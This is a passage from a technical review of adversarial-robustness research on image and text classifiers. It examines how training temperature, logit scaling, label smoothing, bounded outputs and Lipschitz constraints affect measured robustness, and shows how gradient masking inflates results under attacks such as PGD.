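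Xuan and colleagues also compared logits before and after PGD. In networks trained at low T, PGD lowered the correct class's logit and raised a wrong class's logit. In networks trained at high T, the logits hardly changed. A robust network would behave like this, but so would any network if the attack had no gradient to follow and left the image near its starting point.

### The explanation from missing targets

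Xuan and colleagues have a different explanation. An attack usually pushes the input towards the wrong class with the highest probability. They argue that if no wrong class stands out, the attack pushes towards all of them at once, which makes a good direction hard to find.

The evidence is a comparison of each test image's feature vector with the last-layer weight vector of every wrong class. The distances and angles between them became more alike as the training temperature rose, but varied more again at very high temperatures.

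However, they rescaled the distances to a common range before comparing networks, so this evidence concerns relative differences, whereas the softmax depends on absolute ones. If an ordinary network has the logits (5, 1, 0), training at T = 100 gives something like (500, 100, 0), with the same relative spacing. At T = 1, the second class has 2.7 times the weight of the third in the ordinary network and about 10⁴³ times in the new one. Attacking at T = 1 therefore favours the strongest wrong class more in the new network. The wrong classes would have similar weights only if their logits were within a fraction of one unit of each other while the correct class led by hundreds.

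A poor direction is also unlikely to make PGD overestimate accuracy by 57 points. The hypersphere-embedding model discussed earlier does give its wrong classes similar weights, but ordinary PGD overestimated its accuracy by only about 8 points.

Xuan and colleagues add that the gradient is also small in networks trained at high T, which contradicts their statement that the gradients were not attenuated. A small gradient weakens PGD only when rounding removes some or all of it.

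### Robust to untargeted attacks only

Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not resist targeted attacks, which do not have to weigh one wrong class against another. They count DLR and FAB as targeted because each selects a single wrong class to aim for. By that definition, an attack with the usual margin loss is also targeted. Xuan and colleagues report no results for DLR, FAB or any attack on a class chosen in advance.

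A network that is vulnerable to targeted attacks also has low robust accuracy in the untargeted setting, because an attacker who will accept any wrong class can run a targeted attack on each one. At most, the networks trained at high temperature resist attacks that use one loss function at one attack temperature.

The most useful missing experiment is to run PGD at the training temperature, with the same networks, perturbation limit and number of steps. It would also distinguish between the two explanations. If the lack of a clear target protects the network, PGD should still fail, because dividing the logits by 100 evens out the weights of the wrong classes. If underflow is the cause, the gradient should no longer vanish and accuracy should fall to nearly zero.

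### A weak version of the Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD reduced the T = 1 network's accuracy to 0%, so it found an adversarial example for every image the network had classified correctly. C&W missed about a fifth of them, which left accuracy at 19.19%. The increase to 37.32% under C&W with high-temperature training may therefore not reflect a gain in robustness.

Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ∞ attack succeeded on every image against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with an average change of less than half the 8/255 limit. The version that Xuan and colleagues used must have been much weaker, perhaps because it took too few steps or used a poor setting.

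Accuracy under the C&W attack also varied between networks with no robustness. PGD reduced the ResNet50s trained at T = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 to 0% accuracy, while C&W left them with 27.79%, 16.03% and 19.19%. If accuracy under C&W can differ by 12 points between networks whose true robust accuracy is zero, a rise of 18 points is weak evidence of a gain in robustness.

### Further attacks on the same networks

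Yang (2024) had already reported a stronger test of the ResNet50s, with three more attacks, in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta. Yang also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which leaves these results out.

| Training T | PGD | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | C&W, ℓ₂ version | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 83.18% | 0.40% |
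| 1 | 0% | 0% | 19.09% | 0.45% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 0.02% | 3.14% | 0.54% |
| 30 | 91.09% | 81.54% | 1.33% | 0.83% |
| 100 | 94.29% | 84.63% | 0.53% | 2.95% |
| 150 | 94.52% | 84.96% | 0.43% | 6.17% |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy at T = 100 to 2.95%, 91 points below the result for PGD, which had full access to the network. The transformer's accuracy was 97.87% under PGD and 3.08% under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, the transformer trained at T = 100 kept 86.99% accuracy under PGD and 0.53% under Square Attack. Square Attack presumably had a perturbation limit of 8/255, because Yang gives that limit for all the ℓ∞ attacks and says that Square Attack ran with its software's default settings.

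The true gain for the ResNet50 at T = 100 is therefore at most about 3 points. Even those points may not be real, because Square Attack searches at random and can miss adversarial examples. At T = 1, for example, it left 0.45% accuracy, while PGD left none.

The thesis also casts doubt on one of the published figures. Its detailed results give 35.43% for the ℓ∞ version of C&W at T = 100 and list the paper's 37.32% under T = 150.

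Under the ℓ₂ version of C&W, accuracy falls steadily as the training temperature rises, which seems to show the opposite of the published claim. This trend is probably misleading as well. Yang fixed the attack's constant c at 0.01, a value at which the attack rarely succeeded in Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST. Making the logits 100 times larger has the same effect as raising c to 1, which is about where the attack began to succeed every time. A larger c also produces larger changes to the image, and Yang does not report their size, so these results are weak evidence about accuracy within a fixed limit. The transformer's accuracy instead rises from 58.63% at T = 1 to 69.74% at T = 100, so logit scale does not explain all the results.

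Xuan and colleagues also report some benefits that do not depend on an attack. They tested the networks on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Raising T from 1 to 30 increased the ResNet50's average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 72.53% to 74.93%. On CIFAR-100, T = 10 raised it from 46.47% to 50.67%. The transformer gained nothing. The pattern reversed under Gaussian noise, where the ResNet50 trained at T = 0.1 was the most accurate, at 64.07%, compared with 45.40% at T = 1 and 44.68% at T = 100.

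### Text classifiers trained at T = 200

Raina and colleagues have better evidence for a real gain, because they recalibrated each network before attacking it. They trained DeBERTa on the Rotten Tomatoes movie reviews with gradient normalisation, once at T = 200 and once at T = 1, and compared the two networks.

| | Trained at T = 1, calibrated | Trained at T = 200, calibrated | Trained at T = 200, as deployed |
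|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.56% | 87.55% | 87.55% |
| BAE | 32.40% | 35.83% | 38.87% |
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 26.83% | 56.62% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 31.49% | 61.01% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 35.18% | 67.20% |

With calibration, high-temperature training adds 8 points under TextFooler, 10 under PWWS and 14 under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered reviews falls by one point. Without calibration, the gain under TextFooler would appear to be 38 points.

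The size of the gain is uncertain. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the standard deviation under TextFooler was 4.57 points at T = 200, compared with 0.48 at T = 1. Of the six temperatures tried, T = 200 also gave the highest accuracy under TextFooler, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain. Still, accuracy rose under all four attacks, and it was above the baseline at every higher temperature. At T = 2,000, for example, it was 25.02% under TextFooler.

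The results of Wang and Lin show how much calibration matters. They trained the same three types of network on the same reviews at T = 10, and ran TextFooler without reporting any calibration. The table sets their results beside the calibrated ones from Raina and colleagues:

| Network | Uncalibrated, T = 1 | Uncalibrated, T = 10 | Calibrated, T = 1 | Calibrated, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.94% | 35.27% | 21.01% | 25.88% |
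| RoBERTa | 6.75% | 42.40% | 17.01% | 21.96% |
| DeBERTa | 9.94% | 47.84% | 18.79% | 23.23% |

The gains are between 31 and 38 points without calibration and about 5 points with it. The two experiments must also have differed in other ways, because their baselines are far apart. But the gains within each experiment are consistent across three networks, and most of the difference between the two sets of gains looks like illusory robustness that calibration removes.

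### Other tasks

The gain did not appear on every dataset. The table shows DeBERTa's calibrated accuracy under TextFooler. The middle temperature was 20 for the tweets and the full news dataset, and 10 for the other datasets.

| Task | Training texts | T = 1 | T = 10 or 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | 3,670 | 38.83% | 43.92% | 35.63% |
| Movie reviews | 8,530 | 18.79% | 23.23% | 24.82% |
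| Grammatical acceptability | 8,550 | 5.43% | 9.17% | 9.04% |
| Emotions in tweets | 16,000 | 6.53% | 6.42% | 7.55% |
| Matching answers to questions | 105,000 | 20.71% | 18.92% | 22.96% |
| News topics | 96,000 | 29.46% | 23.50% | not reported |
| News topics, smaller sample | 10,000 | 32.33% | 38.33% | 30.33% |

The differences for paraphrase detection were no larger than the 4 to 6 point spread between training runs. On the tweets, accuracy under attack reached 11.82% at T = 200, but accuracy without an attack fell by 7 points. On the news dataset, a higher temperature made the classifier less robust, except when Raina and colleagues trained on about a tenth of the articles.

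They do not explain the reversal on the news dataset. High temperature may act as a regulariser, a restraint on training that helps most when data are scarce. The clearest gains came from the datasets with about 10,000 texts or fewer. If so, another regulariser at T = 1 might work just as well.

### Controls on the text results

Raina and colleagues ruled out several simpler causes. They doubled the number of passes through the data in case the ordinary network needed more training, but its accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 18.76%, while the T = 200 network scored 25.48%. Gradient normalisation did not explain the gain either. Without it, the T = 200 network still scored 26.85% under TextFooler, although its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 85.12%.

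Their transfer test is less informative, because transferred attacks are too weak here to show whether a gain is real. They took texts that fooled an ordinary network and tried them on the one trained at T = 200, which kept 46.90% accuracy under TextFooler. They concluded that an attacker could not use transfer to undo the gain. But DDi-AT, the overconfident network described earlier, kept 52.47% accuracy on similar texts, although its calibrated accuracy was only 18.36%.

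The calibration also needs checking. In a saturated network, nearly all of the loss comes from the 12% or so of reviews it gets wrong, and is roughly 0.12d/T, where d is the typical logit gap on those reviews. Plain gradient descent from a T near 1, with the paper's learning rate of 0.01, would raise T to about the cube root of 18d after the maximum of 5,000 steps. If d is 100, T reaches 12, and the scaled gap, d/T, is about 8, which is small enough for TextFooler to rank edits. If d is 1,000, T reaches only 26, and the scaled gap is about 38, so the probabilities for many edits would still round to the same value.

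Mean confidence after calibration would show whether this happened. Raina and colleagues report it for two other overconfident networks, where it was about 90%, close to the networks' accuracy. For the network trained at T = 200, they did not report it or search for the most damaging attack temperature. Until someone does either, some of the remaining 8 points could still be an illusion.

It is also unclear whether the gain requires a high temperature. Raina and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. Apart from the effects of weight decay and AdamW's small constant ε, training at T = 200 is therefore equivalent to training at T = 1 with the last layer's starting weights and learning rate both divided by 200. Making these two changes at T = 1 should give the same gain and keep the logits closer to their usual size, so attacks could be run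 without calibration.

### Logit gap and distance to the boundary

Raina and colleagues suggest that high-temperature training works because the network makes up for the division by T by pushing the logits apart. They confirmed that the range of the logits grew with the training temperature. They argue that an attacker then has to change the logits more to change the predicted class, which makes the network harder to fool.

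The growth of the logits follows from the loss. With two classes and a logit gap of d, the force with which training increases the gap is

(1/T) / (1 + exp(d/T))

At T = 1, a misclassified review with a gap of −4 gets about 55 times as much force as a correctly classified one with a gap of 4. At T = 200, it gets only 1.02 times as much. Training at high T therefore keeps widening the gap on reviews that the network already classifies well.

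But a wider gap does not by itself put adversarial examples further away. For small changes to an image, the estimate that FAB uses applies:

distance ≈ logit gap / rate at which the gap shrinks as the image changes

Multiplying all the logits by 200 multiplies both the gap and the rate by 200, so the distance stays the same. The distance grows only if the gap increases by a larger factor than the rate.

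The low-temperature copy in the same paper had much wider logit gaps than the original, but after calibration it was no more accurate under TextFooler. If training at T = 200 really added 8 points, it must have done more than enlarge the logits.

Raina and colleagues also suggest that a high temperature may flatten the loss around the training data, which researchers have linked to better generalisation and robustness in image classifiers. They leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

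In text, the equivalent of the distance is the share of the logit gap that each word swap removes. Suppose a swap typically lowers a gap of 4 by 1, so four swaps change the prediction. If training at high T raises the gap to 800 and each swap lowers it by 200, four swaps are still enough. If each swap lowers it by only 100, the attacker needs eight, and the network is harder to fool. An evaluator could measure this share on both networks using the same reviews and swaps, then rerun the attacks with edits ranked by logit gap, which would not require calibration.

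## Judging gains from adversarial training and logit penalties

Many defences change the scale of the logits along with something else, such as the training images, the labels or the loss, so any gain may come from that other change. The logits can also end up too small for PGD to work well, as they did in the hypersphere-embedding model.

### Temperature on the unaltered images

Xuan and colleagues followed their tests of ordinary training with a preliminary experiment on adversarial training. They trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

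L = CE(z(x)/T, y) + CE(z(x′), y)

where x is the unaltered image and x′ is its adversarial version, so T applies only to the unaltered images. Their only attack was 20-step PGD:

| T | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.98% | 35.93% |
| 1 | 85.67% | 42.63% |
| 10 | 81.71% | 40.95% |
| 30 | 82.62% | 44.96% |
| 50 | 83.75% | 48.61% |
| 70 | 84.28% | 49.16% |
| 100 | 84.27% | 48.53% |

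Saturation is unlikely here because the adversarial term stays at T = 1 and the network still misclassifies about half of the adversarial images. If its logits grew 70 times larger, those mistakes would greatly increase the loss, since an image with a logit gap of −100 adds about 100. Accuracy without an attack also stayed near 84%, which is typical of adversarial training, whereas ordinary training gave the same kind of network about 95%. These networks probably have real robustness, but most of it would come from the adversarial training.

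The extra 6.5 points at T = 70 may have little to do with softened probabilities. During training, an image's gradient on its correct class's logit has size (1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of that class. If p is 0.8 for an unaltered image and 0.3 for its adversarial version, the gradients at T = 1 are 0.2 and 0.7. At T = 70, the unaltered image's probability drops to roughly 0.1, and its gradient to 0.9/70, or about 0.013. Raising T therefore almost removes the unaltered images from training, which makes the method close to the original one of Mądry and colleagues. The result at T = 0.5 fits this explanation. Unaltered images that the network misclassifies can have larger gradients at that temperature, and the network was more accurate without an attack and less accurate under one.

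Removing unaltered images from adversarial training can raise robustness without any change in temperature. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using either an equal mix of unaltered and adversarial images or adversarial images alone. Dropping the unaltered images raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 9.4% to 16.3%, but did not help on CIFAR-10. The obvious control for the temperature experiment would keep T at 1 and multiply the loss on unaltered images by 1/70. The networks also need testing with a margin-loss attack or AutoAttack, because the gain under PGD was 6.5 points and PGD has overestimated the accuracy of some other adversarially trained models by more than that.

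### Soft labels from a low-temperature teacher

In *LTD*, Chen and Lee (2021) combined temperature with adversarial training in a different way and used a much better test. In low temperature distillation, an ordinary teacher network labels the training images at a relatively low temperature, such as 5. The student learns from those soft labels, and a second term in its loss penalises any difference between its outputs on an image and on the adversarial version. The student trains and runs at the same fixed temperature, so only the teacher's temperature changes.

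Chen and Lee measured robustness with AutoAttack. Their best CIFAR-10 figure, 58.19%, came from a larger network than their other CIFAR-10 results, and also used adversarial weight perturbation, a technique that disturbs the network's weights during training. Comparisons on networks of equal size give a better idea of what the soft labels added:

| Dataset and base method | Without soft labels | With soft labels |
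|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.08% | 55.09% |
| CIFAR-10, weight perturbation | 56.17% | 56.90% |
| CIFAR-100, weight perturbation | 28.86% | 31.13% |

On ImageNet, the method reached 42.08%, against 38.14% for the best leaderboard entry with the same architecture. That entry was trained with another group's method, so other differences may also contribute to the 4-point gap.

The soft labels themselves seem to matter more than their temperature. Chen and Lee varied the teacher's T for the TRADES version:

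| Teacher's T | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 1 | 84.51% | 54.38% |
| 2 | 84.96% | 54.90% |
| 5 | 86.20% | 55.09% |
| 10 | 84.72% | 53.56% |
| 12 | 77.45% | 43.85% |
| 15 | 94.72% | 0.00% |
| 20 | 94.39% | 0.00% |

Of the 2-point gain, 1.3 points were already there at T = 1, and the best temperature added only 0.7. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points across three TRADES training runs on the same architecture. The result at T = 3 (55.03%) was also higher than at T = 1, so moderate temperatures may help a little, but repeated runs are needed to confirm a difference this small.

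Chen and Lee give two reasons for ruling out gradient masking. They argue that masking in defensive distillation came from a mismatch between training and test temperatures, which their student does not have, and they point out that AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The second reason is stronger, because their own table contradicts the first. At a teacher temperature of 15, the student's temperature was still fixed, yet the network looked almost perfectly robust during training and had no robustness under AutoAttack.

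This failure probably differs from the one in defensive distillation. Suppose the teacher's top logit leads nine equal competitors by 10. The teacher's label then gives the top class a probability of 0.45 at T = 5, but only 0.18 at T = 15. The student can match the second label with a logit gap of 0.67, so its logits should be unusually small. Small logits make PGD push toward all the wrong classes at once, but that alone is unlikely to hide every adversarial example. Chen and Lee attribute the failure to the probability given to irrelevant classes, and do not report the student's logit gaps or the shape of its loss.

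The collapse was visible without a strong attack. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it rose from about 85% to almost 95%, as if the network had been trained without useful adversarial examples.

### GAIRAT and the logit scaling attack

Small logits also explain much of what went wrong with geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training, or GAIRAT. This method gives more weight to training images that lie close to the decision boundary. It counts the number of PGD steps κ, out of K, that an image withstands before the network misclassifies it, and weights the image's loss by

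w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

before normalising the weights. With λ = 3 and K = 10, an image that fails within five steps has a weight of almost 1, while an image that withstands all ten has a weight of 0.018. The images that the network already classifies well, which normally drive the growth of the logits, then have little influence.

GAIRAT's designers reported 53.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, about 7 points higher than standard adversarial training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack, an attack temperature of 0.1. The table also includes friendly adversarial training, which uses milder adversarial examples. The figures at T = 1 come from the methods' own papers. PGD+ takes 40 steps from each of five random starts.

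| Training method | PGD, T = 1 | PGD, T = 0.1 | PGD+, T = 1 | PGD+, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Hitaj and colleagues varied T from 0.01 to 100 and found the lowest accuracy at T = 0.1 for GAIRAT and at T = 1 for the other two networks. Attacking GAIRAT at T = 0.1 moved it from the most robust of the three to the least. The same temperature weakened the attack on the other two, so an evaluator who had tried only T = 0.1 would have overrated friendly adversarial training by more than 20 points. Running PGD for 200 finer steps hardly affected GAIRAT's accuracy, which made the original result look more solid than it was.

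Hitaj and colleagues say that the scaling restores the flow of gradients to the image. It probably helps by improving the gradient's direction instead, since PGD doesn't use the gradient's length. Kanai and colleagues found that the average logit gap on adversarial versions of the training images at the end of training was 3.66 after standard adversarial training and 0.26 after GAIRAT. Dividing the logits by T = 0.1 increases these gaps to about 37 and 2.6. The larger gap is in the range where 32-bit arithmetic loses the correct class's term, while the smaller one lets PGD concentrate on the runner-up class.

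### What stronger attacks left

Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and they warned that a single scale for all images might not be the best attack. Kanai and colleagues later tested GAIRAT and several similar methods more thoroughly. MAIL, one of these, also gives more weight to images near the boundary, but measures closeness by the probabilities. SPSA is an attack that estimates the gradient from random changes to the image. All the figures are averages over three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an ε of 8/255:

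| Method | Average gap in training | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 3.66 | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| MART | 3.46 | 54.0% | 48.7% | 54.2% | 46.9% |
| MMA | −0.56 | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0% | 42.1% | 49.1% | 39.6% |
| SOVR | 4.34 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 57.7% | 49.4% |

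GAIRAT's lead of 9.5 points under PGD became a deficit of more than 10 under AutoAttack. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss in the attack alone lowered its accuracy by 22 points. SPSA, which uses no gradients from the model, lowered accuracy almost 15 points more than ordinary PGD did, a clear sign of gradient masking.

GAIRAT and MAIL had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of the methods compared, and Kanai and colleagues give this as the reason both resisted PGD. But the gaps between their logits are too small to make the gradient underflow, so the 22-point drop under the margin loss again suggests that the gradient's direction is the problem. The drop was only 8 points for the hypersphere-embedding model, so small logits can make PGD overestimate robustness by much more than that case suggested.

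SOVR is the method that Kanai and colleagues propose. For the images with the smallest logit gaps it replaces cross-entropy with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

L = −z_y + Σₖ log(1 + exp(zₖ))

In a simplified model of training, Kanai and colleagues prove that this loss eventually makes the logit gap twice as large as cross-entropy does. In real adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.87. Larger logits would not help on their own, but the researchers also measured how fast the logits change with the image, and found that SOVR widened the gaps without a matching rise in those rates. SOVR has the lowest accuracy in the table under ordinary PGD and the highest under AutoAttack, so a designer who relied on PGD would have rejected it.

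The SOVR networks also show the limits of logit scaling as an attack. Kanai and colleagues ran PGD on them with the logits multiplied by 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. On CIFAR-10, the lowest accuracy in these tests was still above the 49.4% measured under AutoAttack.

### Squeezed logits and smoothed labels

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, deliberately made the logits small, which GAIRAT did by accident. They hoped to get the benefits of adversarial training without generating adversarial examples. They started from FAB's estimate of the distance to the boundary, which is the logit gap divided by the rate at which the gap shrinks. Adversarial training reduced both the gap and the rate, but it reduced the rate much more, so they asked whether forcing the logits to be small would also reduce the rate.

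Scaling down the last layer would shrink the logits without making the network any more robust. On MNIST, networks trained only to have small logits had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD. Results improved greatly when Shafahi and colleagues also added random noise to the training images, and all their claims are about small logits and noise combined.

They made the logits small in two ways. Logit squeezing adds a penalty, with weight β, on the overall size of the logits. Label smoothing replaces the usual label with one that gives the correct class 1 − α(1 − 1/N) and each other class α/N, where N is the number of classes. The logit gap that fits such a label best follows directly from the ratio of these two numbers. The table compares this gap with accuracy under 20-step PGD for four CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in α:

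| α | Best-fitting logit gap | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 37.67% | 39.60% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 40.22% | 39.96% |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 39.20% | 37.73% |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 53.93% | 40.68% |

Raising α from 0.8 to 0.95 seems to add almost 15 points of robustness against attacks that use cross-entropy, but only 3 against attacks that use the margin loss. With still more noise and longer training, a network at α = 0.95 kept 46.82% accuracy under cross-entropy and 19.27% under the margin loss. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the two accuracies were within about a point of each other.

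The best squeezed network did better. With β = 10, it kept 49.73% under the margin loss, compared with 46.90% for adversarial training, and it was also 3 points more accurate without an attack. Shafahi and colleagues then gave the attack more steps:

| PGD steps, margin loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

They acknowledge that the squeezed network is less robust than an adversarially trained one under such strong attacks. On CIFAR-100 they still claim an advantage, with 26.00% accuracy after 200 attack steps against 16.50% for the adversarially trained network. But the attacks in that comparison use only cross-entropy loss, which is unreliable when logits are small, and the adversarially trained network was trained on weak two-step attacks.

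Shafahi and colleagues argue that their network did not mask gradients, because its accuracy fell to zero when they removed the limit on how much the attack could change the input. They also found that eight more random starts lowered accuracy under the cross-entropy attack by less than 3 points. They did not combine many starts with many steps, and neither check rules out a smaller error in the measured robustness.

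### When restarts matter more than scale

Mosbach and colleagues had made that combination a year earlier. They tested logit squeezing and two forms of logit pairing, another family of penalties. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed logit pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). It penalises differences between the logits of two images. Clean logit pairing compares two unaltered images, while adversarial logit pairing compares an image with its adversarial version. Both penalties also reward small logits, because shrinking all the logits shrinks every difference between them.

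Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD attacks from 1.5% to 27.9%. Mosbach and colleagues recount that, within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the accuracy of one such model to 0.6%. That model had been trained on unaltered images, but Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training, so Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions.

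The tests used PGD with a tuned step size and number of steps, run from up to 10,000 random starts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 was 16/255, twice the usual one, so all the accuracies there are low.

| Training method | MNIST, ordinary PGD | MNIST, strongest PGD | CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD | CIFAR-10, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
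| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training, half the images | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| The same, with adversarial pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| The same, with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The squeezed MNIST network lost 66 points of accuracy, while the adversarially trained one lost about 7 under the same attack. This also casts doubt on the MNIST figures of Shafahi and colleagues, because one of their networks, with the same penalty weight and amount of noise, kept 72.44% accuracy under 40-step PGD, close to the 70.6% here. Their best CIFAR-10 network used a much heavier penalty and a smaller ε, so the table does not show how robust it was, but its 40.94% accuracy could well fall further.

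The trouble here was that the loss had several separate peaks around many images, and PGD climbed whichever was nearest. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a loss of 2.3, above which a ten-class network must be wrong. Changing the attack temperature is a poor remedy. With two classes it cannot help at all, because the cross-entropy at every T rises and falls with the same logit gap, so it peaks in the same places. An evaluator needs larger steps and many more starts.

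A black-box attack would have given some warning. SPSA reduced the squeezed network's accuracy on MNIST to 54.1%, well below the 70.6% under ordinary PGD but still far above 5.0%.

Adversarial logit pairing held up better. It added about 3 points on CIFAR-10 when half of the training images were adversarial, and nothing when all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet the corresponding gains were 4.1 and 0.2 points, though a model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether even the larger gains are real, because pairing may only have distorted the loss in a way that their attack could not fully overcome.

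### Bounded and saturating outputs

A designer can also limit the logits with a fixed function instead of a penalty. Kanai and four co-authors presented a defence of this kind in 2021. Xuan and colleagues mention it among the methods that combine several techniques, which makes the effect of temperature hard to isolate.

If the function always increases and is the same for every class, it preserves the order of the logits, just as a temperature does. Every adversarial example therefore still works after the function is added to a trained network. As with a training temperature, any real gain must come from training with the function.

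Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, used such functions to remove the gradient on purpose. They reasoned that defensive distillation leaves targeted attacks with a usable gradient, so they passed each logit through a sigmoid, which squeezes it between 0 and 1, or a tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1. During training they first divided the logits by a temperature of 20 on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, and they dropped this division after training.

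With tanh, every path from the loss back to the image includes the factor

1 − tanh²(z)

for the logit in question. A logit that reaches 50 in training at T = 50 gives tanh(1), or about 0.76, and a usable gradient. In the deployed network it gives tanh(50), which a computer rounds to exactly 1, and the factor becomes zero. In 32-bit arithmetic this happens for any logit above about 9. Tuna and colleagues recommend high numerical precision, but 64-bit arithmetic only raises the threshold to about 19.

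The paper says that the method can "zero out (mask) the gradients", and presents this as the defence. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 at two limits. The iterative attack is essentially PGD without a random start.

| Attack | ε | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3/255 | 72.38% | 13.88% | 4.07% | 1.64% |
| FGSM | 6/255 | 80.58% | 13.85% | 4.04% | 1.70% |
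| Iterative | 3/255 | 93.53% | 15.01% | 2.61% | 0.95% |
| Iterative | 6/255 | 96.75% | 15.11% | 3.07% | 1.14% |
| Iterative, targeted | 6/255 | 68.16% | 73.07% | 0.60% | 0.29% |

Two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list appear in these results. Doubling ε barely raised the attack success rates on the new networks, and the one-step attack succeeded more often than the iterative one on both.

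The tanh network also resisted Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary much as FAB does. These attacks succeeded on at most 1.75% of images, but on almost every image when used against the ordinary network. Tuna and colleagues credit DeepFool's failure to the extra nonlinearity. A simpler reason is that both attacks use the scores that enter the softmax, and here those scores come after the tanh. A margin loss avoids saturation in the softmax but cannot restore a gradient that has vanished in the tanh.

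The usual check of the logit gap would also miss the problem. After the tanh, two scores can differ by at most 2, so the highest probability a ten-class network can give is about 0.45, or about 0.23 with a sigmoid. Both networks' confidence therefore looks unusually low. An evaluator would find the cause by computing the gradient of each layer's output in turn and seeing where it becomes zero.

The attacker can get around the tanh or sigmoid by deleting it from the private copy and attacking the logits underneath, or by putting the training temperature back inside it. The deployed network rounds all large logits to the same score, so the correct class and a wrong class may tie at 1. The attacker should continue until the correct class's logit is low enough to break the tie, then confirm the result on the deployed network.

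Tuna and colleagues tried neither remedy. They say Square Attack can break defences that mask gradients, but they did not run it. Even Square Attack might struggle on these networks, because many small changes to an image would leave the rounded scores unchanged. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network would avoid that problem, as would a label-only attack.

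## Choosing the temperature when the Lipschitz constant is fixed

An ordinary network can cancel a change in its training temperature by rescaling the weights of its last layer. A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant cannot do this, because its layers limit how fast the logits can change with the input. Its training temperature therefore still affects the logit gaps after training, and each gap guarantees a distance from the input within which no adversarial example exists. These guarantees do not depend on any attack, so a failed attack cannot inflate them.

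### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the most its logits can change per unit of change in the input. In the ℓ₂ norm, a network F has constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how designers keep L under control. The constants of successive layers multiply, so 18 layers with a constant of 1.2 each give a network whose constant is at most 1.2¹⁸, or about 27. If every layer has a constant of 1, so does the whole network, which is then called 1-Lipschitz.

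Common activation functions already have a constant of 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the most that W can stretch any vector. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, limit it by training an unrestricted matrix P and multiplying each column i by

dᵢ = ( Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ )^(−1/2)

before using it. If the columns are perpendicular, this only divides each one by its length. If they overlap, it shrinks them further, and Prach and Lampert prove that the result never stretches a vector. Other designs use matrices that preserve length exactly, or an optimiser that moves only among such matrices.

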